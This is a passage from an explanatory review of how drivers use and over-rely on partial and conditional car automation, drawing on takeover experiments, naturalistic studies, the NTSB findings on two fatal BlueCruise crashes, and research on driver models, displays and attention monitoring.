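| Time budget | Takeover time | Time left | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.10 s | 2.90 s | 97 m | 5.7 m/s² |
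| 7 seconds | 2.89 s | 4.11 s | 137 m | 4.1 m/s² |

People with 5 seconds to take over started to act 0.8 seconds sooner but had 40 metres less in which to stop or change lanes. They had probably seen less of the traffic around them too. Karimi (2025) notes that most research finds that short time budgets lead to faster but worse takeovers. Sekadakis and Yannis likewise found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes.

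In the 2016 experiment, however, the conditions with longer takeover times had more crashes. Every driver there had the same 7-second time budget, so any delay left less time for the manoeuvre. When the time budget varies, a short takeover time often means that the driver had no time to spare. Takeover times are therefore worth comparing only between drivers with the same time budget in the same scene. Even then, a slower takeover isn't necessarily worse, because the driver may have used the extra half-second to look over her shoulder.

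The usual measures of takeover quality can be misleading too. A driver who brakes very hard keeps a long time to collision with the vehicle ahead, which looks like a good takeover, but the braking may frighten her passengers or cause the car behind to hit hers.

### How much time is enough?

The most recent synthesis is a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), the published version of their 2025 paper. They divide the time budget into two parts:

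time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left, once she starts to act, to complete the manoeuvre and stabilise the car. If it is negative, the car reaches the hazard before she acts.

Drivers given more time to take back control seem to use little of the extra time before acting. In an experiment by Wu and co-authors (2024), included in Liang and colleagues' review, takeover time averaged 2.07 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds and 2.98 seconds with a budget of 7. Drivers therefore used about one of the four extra seconds before acting and had the other three for the manoeuvre. With a budget of 15 seconds, they took only 3.08 seconds.

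Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds to take back control, but researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. For ten studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended budget to find the buffer. The buffer averaged 6 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

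That ratio is a loose guide. Wu and co-authors' recommendation of 15 seconds accounts for a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the average falls to about 5.3. Each study could recommend only a budget close to those it had tested, and several tested just two. Some studies judged success by whether manoeuvres were safe, and others by drivers' stated preferences.

Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then get slightly worse, but they have not fitted this curve to data. A driver who gets a request long before she can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is less so and may depend on the driver. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

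If takeover time varies so much, a fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long a driver will need and add a buffer. The prediction could use, for example, whether the driver is looking at the road. But a car can give a longer warning only if it detects the problem earlier. If a stopped vehicle first comes into view 233 metres ahead, a car travelling at 120 km/h can give at most 7 seconds' warning unless it slows down by itself.

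### When the car gives no warning

If the automation fails without a takeover request, the driver has to notice the problem herself and may never begin the takeover.

In 1999, Dick de Waard and co-authors tested this with 20 people in a simulator. The cars drove themselves on an automated motorway, in some conditions as part of a closely spaced line of vehicles. In the emergency condition, the automation failed to control the speed properly, and the car would end up 0.1 metres from another vehicle unless the driver took over. Half of the drivers did nothing, according to de Waard's presentation *Automatisch rijden* ("Automated driving").

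These drivers did not respond, but the experiment doesn't show whether they detected the problem. They may have noticed the shrinking gap and expected the automation to deal with it. Participants rated the emergency condition as the riskiest, so at least some of them knew afterwards that it had been dangerous. A clearer signal would help drivers who miss a failure, but those who see it and wait need a better idea of what the car can't do.

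In the Munich experiment, by contrast, one driver missed one of 216 takeover requests. The comparison is rough, because the Munich drivers heard a beep and saw an obstacle appear, while the 1999 failure developed without an alert. Still, the gap between half of the drivers and almost none is far larger than would be expected from the 0.58 seconds that a takeover request saves on average in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

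That average understates the value of a request because it covers only people who responded. If ten drivers take over after 3 seconds and ten never do, the average takeover time is 3 seconds, the same as if all twenty had taken over after 3 seconds. For silent failures, the share of drivers who respond in time is a better measure.

### What takeover time reveals about reliance

Conditional automation allows drivers to look away from the road until they receive a request to take over, so a slow response is not evidence of overreliance. Their takeover time depends on what they are holding, how much traffic there is and how much time they think they have. Drivers who distrust the car may even take longer, because they check the road themselves before acting.

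Takeover time is a better measure of monitoring with partial automation, when the car gives no takeover request and the hazard is visible in advance. A driver who was watching the road should respond before one who was not. But two drivers could have the same takeover time even if one saw the hazard early and waited for the car to brake, while the other looked up late and braked at once. A record of where each driver was looking before the hazard appeared would distinguish these cases.

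## What do drivers do with automation on real roads?

In naturalistic studies, cameras and sensors record people's ordinary driving for weeks, including where they look and when they use the automation. The drivers decide when to switch it on, which makes the studies realistic but also makes it hard to tell what the automation changes, because people may use it mostly when driving is easy.

### When do drivers switch automation on?

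People who have partial automation still do most of their driving without it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, ran the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* from 2015 to 2018. In the study, 120 people borrowed instrumented cars for four weeks and drove 216,585 miles. Both speed and steering were automated for 70,384 of those miles, about a third.

Drivers don't use automation all the time on highways either. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, ran the study jointly with MIT's AgeLab. On roads with entrance and exit ramps, at speeds above 25 mph, people drove without automation 62% of the time, with adaptive cruise control alone 15% of the time, and with Pilot Assist, Volvo's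 partial automation, 23% of the time.

Drivers varied widely around the average. Nine of the 29 accounted for 82% of the hours with Pilot Assist. These nine took part last, after two software updates, and drove much more than the other 20. Their training had also emphasised the system's benefits, while the others' training had emphasised its limits. Any of these differences could explain why the nine used Pilot Assist so much.

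The novelty may also have worn off. Pilot Assist was on for 28% of driving time in the first two weeks and 16% in the last two.

Drivers also switch between automated and manual driving within a trip. MIT researchers studied Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Drivers took control far more often than Pnina Gershon, who led the study, had expected, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). She had thought people would switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway.

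Drivers may take control for reasons other than distrust of the car. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, sorted hundreds of takeovers from Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot by how the car moved afterwards. Some drivers braked, swerved right or made an evasive manoeuvre, but others accelerated, perhaps because they wanted to go faster than the automation was driving.

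### Why do drivers switch it off?

To find out what drivers were thinking, Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 Tesla users. All of them had Autopilot, and 82% also had Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which works on city streets but still requires constant supervision. Nordhoff sorted their answers into 35 reasons why the driver or the car had switched the automation off. These are some of the reasons, with the number of times they came up:

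| Reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Turns, other than left turns across oncoming traffic | 186 |
| Objects and events, such as parked cars, roadworks and emergency vehicles | 149 |
| The driver expected the automation to fail | 138 |
| Ramps, and merging or splitting lanes | 87 |
| Heavy, complex traffic | 80 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| Junctions | 62 |
| A passenger felt uncomfortable | 28 |
| The car braked suddenly | 25 |
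| The car detected that the driver had stopped monitoring | 19 |

The counts measure how often people mentioned a reason, not how often it made them switch the automation off. Nordhoff used a program that searched for terms for each reason within ten words of a term for disengagement. The count for turns could be too high if the program also picked up phrases like "turn it off".

Many drivers took over before anything had gone wrong, because they thought they could handle the situation more safely than the car. This fits Lee and Moray's account, which predicts that people will drive by hand when they trust themselves more than the automation. But the interviews can't show whether the drivers were right to take over, because nobody knows what the car would have done.

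Other people can affect reliance too. Some drivers switched the automation off because a passenger was uncomfortable or because they didn't want to anger other road users. A driver might do this even if she thinks the automation is working well.

A few drivers mentioned being tired or intoxicated. One had left FSD Beta off during a trip because they were tired, which makes sense if supervising the system takes more effort than driving.

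These interviews are self-reports from an unusual group. Nordhoff recruited respondents through online forums, mostly for Tesla owners and enthusiasts, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They probably know more about the system's weaknesses than most owners do.

In *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 people who each drove a car with Super Cruise for a month. After the system handed back control, drivers seemed to look for information about what had happened or what state the automation was in. If they have to look at the instrument panel to find out, they take their eyes off the road just as they start driving again.

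### How long do drivers look away?

Drivers tend to look away from the road less when driving gets harder, but partial automation seems to weaken this habit. Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, using data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars that employees drove both for testing and for ordinary journeys. They analysed 10,139 occasions when a driver used the central touchscreen while the car was moving. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes.

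The average glance at the touchscreen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20% longer with partial automation. Drivers were also more likely to look at the screen for over two seconds at a time, which previous research has linked to a higher risk of crashing. With partial automation, the share of occasions with at least one such glance rose from about 28% to about 59%, making the odds 3.6 times as high.

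Ebel and colleagues also fitted a model that included speed and whether the road was curved. Its coefficients give these chances of at least one glance longer than two seconds:

| | Up to 50 km/h | 50–100 km/h | Above 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, manual driving | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Straight road, partial automation | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Curved road, manual driving | 27% | 17% | 9% |
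| Curved road, partial automation | 37% | 43% | 65% |

People driving by hand took fewer long glances away from the road when they were going faster, and even fewer on curves. With partial automation, they took more long glances on curves as their speed increased. One explanation is that drivers need to watch a curve to stay in their lane only when they are steering. When the car steers, they still need to watch for hazards, but most curves don't have any.

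The 65% figure for fast curves is uncertain because some combinations of conditions had only 30 to 50 occasions of touchscreen use. When drivers used the touchscreen, they also used maps and lists more often with partial automation. These tasks probably take longer than pressing a button, which gives the driver more chances to take at least one long glance. The data cover only occasions when someone used the touchscreen, so they can't show whether automation made people use it more often.

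Other field studies differ on how much longer drivers look away when using automation. Ebel and colleagues cite a study by Morando and co-authors in which glances averaged 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot than in manual driving. Noble and co-authors found no significant change in the average length of glances away from the road. Ebel and colleagues suggest that earlier studies often couldn't separate distracted glances from useful ones, such as mirror checks, which would make an effect harder to detect.

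### What changes after a few weeks?

Some of the Volvo drivers were more distracted with partial automation after two weeks, while others were distracted from the start. Reagan and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups by software version and measured how much of the time they were handling a phone, using the car's controls or screen, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
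|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, people were less distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving at first, but more distracted in the last two weeks. They may have watched an unfamiliar system carefully and then relaxed. Group A also had both hands off the wheel more often with Pilot Assist, an increase from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%.

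The evidence for a change over time is weaker than the percentages suggest. The increase in overall distraction with Pilot Assist was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. Group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from only 36 minutes of driving by ten people, who were distracted for about nine of those minutes. They spent almost all of that time eating, grooming and doing similar activities, so a few long episodes of eating could have produced much of the increase. Their use of phones and the car's controls fell.

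People also used Pilot Assist for a smaller share of their driving in the last two weeks. If they saved it for the dullest stretches of road, they might have been more distracted there even without it.

The nine drivers in Group C, which provides the most data, were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. This was roughly twice as much as in manual driving, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. The 30% figure that Malay Mail (2024) reported for all 29 volunteers applies only to this group. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) quotes Reagan as saying that the researchers couldn't be sure whether the software changes caused the differences between groups.

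Another IIHS and AgeLab study followed 14 people who had never used Autopilot or similar systems as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car reminded them to pay attention when it detected too little steering wheel movement. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, many soon learned how often the reminders came. Malay Mail reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

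These quick responses show that drivers comply with the reminders, but not necessarily that they monitor the road well. A driver can nudge the wheel at each reminder and look at her phone in between.

People's own accounts of their attention are not a reliable substitute for recordings. Nordhoff cites a study of partial automation in which recordings and drivers' own reports both showed more secondary tasks over time, yet the drivers also said they focused more on the road. She also describes a survey by Teoh that gave people the names of five partial automation systems. Respondents were most likely to think it was safe to do other things while driving if the system was called "Autopilot". The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show what owners of these cars do.

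### The fatal BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
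|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Road | Straight, lit, little traffic | Curved, in a work zone, little light at the crash site |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Obstacle | A stopped car in the centre lane | Two stopped cars in the left lane |
| Time available to see it | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, if no other car blocked the view |
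| Last recorded alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before the crash.

The San Antonio driver was 44 and had owned the car since it was new. He was following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds before the crash he looked back and forth between the navigation screen and the road. The NTSB reports in one place that he looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds and in another that he did so for about 1 second. The shorter figure may be his longest single glance. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". The car's monitoring system also classified him as attentive, because a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset its five-second timer.

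The Philadelphia driver was 23, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds before the crash because it couldn't tell whether she was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight.

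The automation was unlikely to help either driver. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not respond to vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. A separate emergency braking system can respond to stationary vehicles, but only when it detects them with high confidence. Ford told the investigators it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car at night at such speeds.

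In Philadelphia, the Ford recorded another car swerving around the stopped vehicles about two seconds before impact. It didn't register a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, and its confidence was then 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, while emergency braking requires a 5.

A stopped car on a quiet highway at night is one of the hazards the automation handles worst, even though such a road looks like an easy place to use it. Drivers had little chance of learning this from the owner's manual, which omitted the fact that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

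Speed made the Philadelphia crash much harder to avoid. The road allowed a view of at least 160 metres. At 71 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond has about 80 metres left and must brake at 6.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is close to emergency braking. At the speed limit of 45 mph, the same driver would have about 109 metres left and would need to brake at only 1.8 m/s².

The NTSB concluded that both drivers were distracted and relied too much on the automation. It also blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment, her speed and Ford's failure to make the automation limit her speed. It named the car's inability to detect the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash.

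The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. People driving by hand also look at navigation screens, but it would be difficult to steer at 75 mph while looking at the road for no more than one second in five. The San Antonio driver had also received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash. In Philadelphia, the NTSB didn't interview the driver or know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. It inferred overreliance partly because she held her phone in a way that avoided further alerts. But drunk drivers also use phones in cars without automation, so it's hard to know how much difference BlueCruise made.

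Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report published by KVIA. That doesn't address the NTSB's main criticisms, which are about how Ford designed the system. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, David Shepardson reports.

### Why a low crash rate can be misleading

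Two crashes can't show whether driving with automation is more dangerous than driving without it. Crashes per mile are also hard to compare, because drivers use automation mainly on certain roads, and those roads may be safer anyway.

In this invented example, people driving by hand have one crash per million miles on highways and four per million on other roads. Each row covers 20 million miles.

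| | Highway miles | Other miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 8 million | 12 million | 8 + 48 = 56 | 2.8 |
| Automation that makes no difference | 18 million | 2 million | 18 + 8 = 26 | 1.3 |
| Automation that causes 50% more crashes on every road | 18 million | 2 million | 27 + 12 = 39 | 1.95 |

Automation that has no effect on safety can appear to cut the crash rate by more than half. Even automation that makes every road more dangerous can have a lower crash rate than manual driving.

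Comparing crashes on the same type of road only partly solves the problem. The Tesla users Nordhoff interviewed often switched the automation off in heavy traffic, in bad weather and near roadworks, so even on the same highway, the miles they drove with it on were probably easier than those they drove by hand. Researchers also have to decide whether to count a crash as one with automation if the driver took over just before it. US rules require manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

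Many crashes may be missing from these statistics. Ford reported 35 crashes with partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. But it learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. The NTSB concluded that the national data are probably incomplete. Calculating crash rates would also require knowing how many miles people drove with the automation on.

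A fairer test would ask the same drivers to leave the automation off on randomly chosen days, so that driving with and without it included similar roads, traffic and weather. Comparing crash rates would need an enormous number of drivers because crashes are so rare, but the test could measure distraction or near misses with far fewer.

Researchers can also use insurance claims to compare all the crashes of cars with and without a feature, whether or not it was on at the time. Drivers' choices about when to use the feature then don't bias the comparison, although buyers of such cars may still differ from other drivers. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that adaptive cruise control may have safety benefits because it controls speed and following distance. Neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a similar benefit from adding automated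 steering.

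## What keeps reliance appropriate when conditions change?

Designers have tried several ways to keep a driver's reliance on automation appropriate. The car can try to detect that she is relying on it too much and warn her, show her what lies ahead, hand back some of the driving so that she stays involved, or turn off its automation when she stops watching the road. But most experiments show only that a remedy changed people's trust or attention, not that it made their reliance more appropriate.

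### Predicting when a driver will use the automation

A car that adapts to its driver needs some estimate of her trust, perceived risk and workload, and it can't observe any of them directly. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, use the same simple equation for all three. For trust it is:

trust next second = a × trust now + b × roadworks + c

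Trust ranges from 0 to 1, and "roadworks" is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number *a* sets how slowly trust changes, *b* sets how much roadworks raise or lower it, and *c* sets any steady drift. Perceived risk and workload have their own values of *a*, *b* and *c*.

In an invented example, *a* is 0.98, *b* is −0.004 and *c* is 0.014. The driver's trust then settles at 0.70 on an ordinary road and falls towards 0.50 in roadworks. If she switches the automation off when her trust drops below 0.60, she does so about 35 seconds after the roadworks begin. If *a* is 0.90 instead, with *b* and *c* adjusted to give the same two trust levels, she switches it off after 7 seconds.

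The model assumes that a driver uses the automation whenever her trust or workload is above its threshold or her perceived risk is below its threshold. Researchers have to estimate 12 values for each person: three thresholds, plus three numbers in each of three equations.

Little evidence supports the workload condition. Jeevanandam and Jain cite a 2019 experiment by Sato and colleagues, in which the harder task barely raised reported workload. In Jeevanandam and Jain's own data, workload affected only one person's use of the automation, perhaps because drivers only had to supervise the car.

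Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove through simulated city streets in a car with conditional automation, which they could switch on and off. At some junctions they rated their trust, perceived risk and workload. When the researchers fitted the model to each person's drive, it reproduced whether the automation was on or off with more than 80% accuracy for 13 of the 16. But for three of those 13, the model never crossed a threshold, so it predicted only that they would carry on as they were.

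In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model to the first half of each person's drive and used it to predict the second half. They did this only for seven people whose whole drive the model had already matched well.

| Participant | Accuracy when fitted to the whole drive | Accuracy when predicting the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 91% | 41% |
| 02 | 90% | 82% |
| 03 | 84% | 82% |
| 06 | 89% | 100% |
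| 09 | 87% | 67% |
| 12 | 84% | 36% |
| 15 | 89% | 88% |

Average accuracy fell from 88% to 71%, and the predictions for two participants were wrong more often than right. Participant 01 had reported no change in workload during the first half, so the model couldn't learn what affected it. For Participant 03, however, about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings were enough to predict all three times the driver took control in the second half.

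### Estimating a range instead of a number

In a later paper, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, keep the equations but allow for them to be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Each second, their program calculates the range of values that trust, risk and workload could have. It then discards the values that don't fit what the driver did:

new range = predicted range ∩ values that fit the driver's behaviour

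The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two ranges. Suppose the program predicts that a driver's trust is between 0.48 and 0.82. She has the automation on, and in the past she has used it only when her trust was above 0.60, so the range narrows to 0.60–0.82. If she then gives a rating that fits any value from 0.65 to 0.75, the range narrows to 0.65–0.75. If the ranges don't overlap, something in the model is wrong, and the program refits it at her next rating.

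The new version also drops the assumption that high trust, low risk or high workload is enough by itself to make someone rely on the automation. It uses each person's behaviour to learn which combinations of these factors predict reliance. For example, one participant was more likely to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65.

Twenty people did the simulator drive. The researchers excluded two who crashed and three who never switched the automation on or off during the part of the drive that the program learned from. The second exclusion matters in practice because the program can't learn from a driver who never switches the automation off, and that driver may be the one who most needs help.

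The paper reports that 15 people remained, but its results table lists 14. For 11 of them, the estimated range overlapped with at least 75% of their later ratings. The percentages suggest that most people gave only a few ratings in that part of the drive, so 75% may mean one miss in four. A wide range also overlaps with ratings more easily. One person's range overlapped with every rating but covered 38% of the possible values, while another's did so covering only 0.4%.

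The researchers also used the ranges to forecast whether the automation would be on. They scored each forecast by how often it gave a higher probability to a moment when the automation was on than to a moment when it was off. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | 15 seconds ahead | 60 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no updates during the test | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Particle filter, a standard method based on probabilities | 0.72 | 0.76 |
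| Range-based estimator | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The estimator's lead over the particle filter is small compared with the differences between people, whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. Forecasts also improved with distance, which is odd because the distant future is usually harder to predict. The longer forecasts may have covered more predictable moments. All the forecasts used the true positions of the roadworks ahead, which a real car would know only with an up-to-date map.

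Neither paper shows that its method works in a new kind of situation. Everyone drove the same route, and the section used to test the equations had the same kind of roadworks as the section used to fit them. Heavy rain or a malfunction could change people's behaviour in ways the equations were not fitted to predict. The automation also never made a mistake, so nobody could overrely on it. Even perfect predictions of when these drivers used the automation would not show whether that use was appropriate.

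When a car acts on such forecasts, its prompts change the behaviour it is meant to interpret. Feng therefore recommends testing driver models with new ways of prompting as well as new people. Researchers should also record when the car gave no prompt, since prompts could look helpful merely because the car issued them in easy situations. Asking a driver how much she trusts the car also takes some of the attention she may need for the road.

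### Do displays improve calibration or only raise trust?

A car can give its driver better information instead of estimating what she thinks. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, tested spoken messages about the road ahead. Thirty people supervised a simulated car at 70 mph while searching a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. The car couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so the driver had to take over when one blocked the lane.

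Each person did three drives, one of them without messages. In another, the car announced a stopped vehicle five seconds before reaching it. In the third, it made the announcement 6.5 seconds before, and at five seconds it added either that no action was needed or that the driver should take control.

| | No messages | Announcement | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
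| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Takeover after the vehicle appeared | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance left when changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and reduced the time people spent looking at the road. People earned a point for every correct search, which encouraged them to look away, but they lost 15 points for getting within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle and 25 for a collision or automatic emergency stop.

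Drivers who got instructions seem to have waited for them. The instruction came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and the average takeover about a second after the instruction. These drivers changed lanes 85 metres from the vehicle, or 2.7 seconds away at 70 mph. With the announcement alone, the average takeover came before the message, so many drivers must have spotted the vehicle themselves.

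Because every message in the experiment was correct, the experiment can't show whether people trusted the car appropriately. Some of the increase in trust was probably justified, since a car that reliably warns about obstacles deserves more of it. But a driver who watches the road an eighth of the time and waits for an instruction has little chance of recovering if the instruction never comes.

Average trust is not enough to tell whether drivers' trust matches the car's reliability in each condition. Suppose drivers rate their trust at 5 out of 10 both on a clear road and in fog, where the car often fails. One display raises both ratings to 7. Another raises trust to 7 on the clear road and lowers it to 3 in the fog. The second display improves calibration, but average trust is still 5, so someone looking only at the average would conclude that the display had no effect.

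Displays that show the car's uncertainty come closer to the second kind. The displays that Helldin, Kunze and their co-authors tested lowered drivers' trust when the car was struggling in poor visibility. To show that such displays improve calibration, researchers would also need to find that drivers trust the car at least as much as before when it is working well.

Drivers' opinions of a display are weak evidence that it works. Petersen and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of the situation higher when they got instructions (4.7 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.3 without them), but the researchers didn't test what people understood. Feng notes that people can rate takeover information more highly without becoming more aware of the situation.

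### Handing work back

People monitor automation better when its reliability varies, but nobody would make a car less reliable to keep its driver alert. Having the person do the automated task manually for a while might have a similar benefit at less risk.

Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) tested this idea over three 30-minute sessions, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment. Automation again monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group had to monitor the gauges without help for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over the gauges.

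During the first 40 minutes with automation, people in every group missed most of the automation's failures. The two groups that then controlled the gauges manually for 10 minutes caught significantly more failures after the automation was turned back on, so the improvement wasn't just a result of doing the task by hand.

A real system could not easily return tasks only to people who are monitoring poorly. To detect that someone has missed an automation failure, the system has to detect the failure itself, and then it could have raised an alarm instead. Returning tasks on a schedule avoids this problem but interrupts people who were monitoring well.

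The timing matters because handing back a task adds work. Hilburn describes adaptive automation that takes on more tasks when a person is busy and returns them when the workload falls. Physiological measurements suggested that this can keep workload manageable. Pupils widen with mental effort, but in heavy traffic people's pupils were about as wide when the automation was always on as when they always worked by hand. Hilburn suggests that their pupils may have had no room to widen further. The automation may also have given little relief when people most needed it.

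To tell whether the timing or the variety helps, an experiment needs a group that gets the same switches at moments unrelated to its own workload. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, used a design of this kind with 36 people. In one group, each person's brain activity determined when a tracking task switched between manual and automatic. Each person in a "yoked" group was paired with someone from the first group and got that partner's switches. If yoked participants do as well as their partners, designers could skip measuring workload.

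Drivers must take over whenever an automated car returns control, and they do so more slowly when they are holding a phone or have other vehicles around them. A car that returns control to keep its driver alert should therefore do so on an easy stretch of road, before the driver needs to be alert.

### Making people think before they see advice

Designers of AI advice systems can add a step that makes people think about the problem themselves. Buçinca and co-authors tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which people had to either give their own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. In an online experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful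 thinking.

Busy people may not have time to answer before seeing the advice. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first reduced overreliance under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but added about 14 seconds per puzzle. About 40% of the advice was flawed, so answering first prevented people from accepting flawed advice on about 6% of puzzles (0.15 × 0.40). People therefore spent nearly four extra minutes for each piece of flawed advice that answering first kept them from accepting.

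As the AI improves, requiring people to give a first answer themselves takes more time for each error it prevents. If only 5% of the AI's advice were flawed and this extra step reduced overreliance by the same amount, preventing one such error would take about half an hour. That could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for sorting hotel reviews. A hospital could require a first answer only when the AI is uncertain or a mistake would do serious harm, provided that the AI's uncertainty is a good predictor of its errors.

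### Watching the driver and limiting the car

Cars with partial automation can check whether the driver is holding the wheel or looking at the road. If she isn't, they can issue increasingly urgent warnings, slow down, or lock her out of the automation for a while.

How well attention reminders work depends on how the car measures attention. Tesla drivers learned to silence reminders by nudging the wheel. In the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the car's five-second timer. A driver could therefore alternate between looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds indefinitely without triggering an alert. She would be looking at the road 4% of the time and, at 70 mph, travelling about 150 metres between glances. A rule based on the total time spent looking away in the past half-minute would detect this pattern.

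A stricter rule also produces more false alarms, which matter most to attentive drivers. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of inattentive moments and mistakes 5% of attentive ones for inattention. About 89% of its detections are correct for a driver who is inattentive 30% of the time, but only about 49% are correct for one who is inattentive 5% of the time. The more attentive driver has more reason to find the alerts annoying, and may ignore them or stop using the automation.

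Some rules now require cars to monitor drivers. EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires cars to warn distracted drivers, and applies to new models from July 2024 and to all new cars from July 2026. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires partially automated cars to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate their warnings if the driver doesn't respond.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must start a manoeuvre to minimise risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The regulation also limits the system to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

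US regulators have acted through recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more alerts, after NHTSA raised concerns that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA began investigating the update in April 2024. Some cars had crashed after receiving it, and owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily opt out again.

Even an effective update would not prevent every crash, so crashes after an update don't prove that it failed. Researchers could learn more by giving the update to randomly chosen cars first and comparing how long drivers look away with and without it. They would need to record for months, because drivers take time to learn how to avoid the warnings.

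Restricting automation to suitable roads has an advantage over alerts because it doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation. But map-based restrictions can rule out city streets more easily than sudden hazards, such as a car that has just broken down on a highway. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on highways where the system was available.

### What training can and can't do

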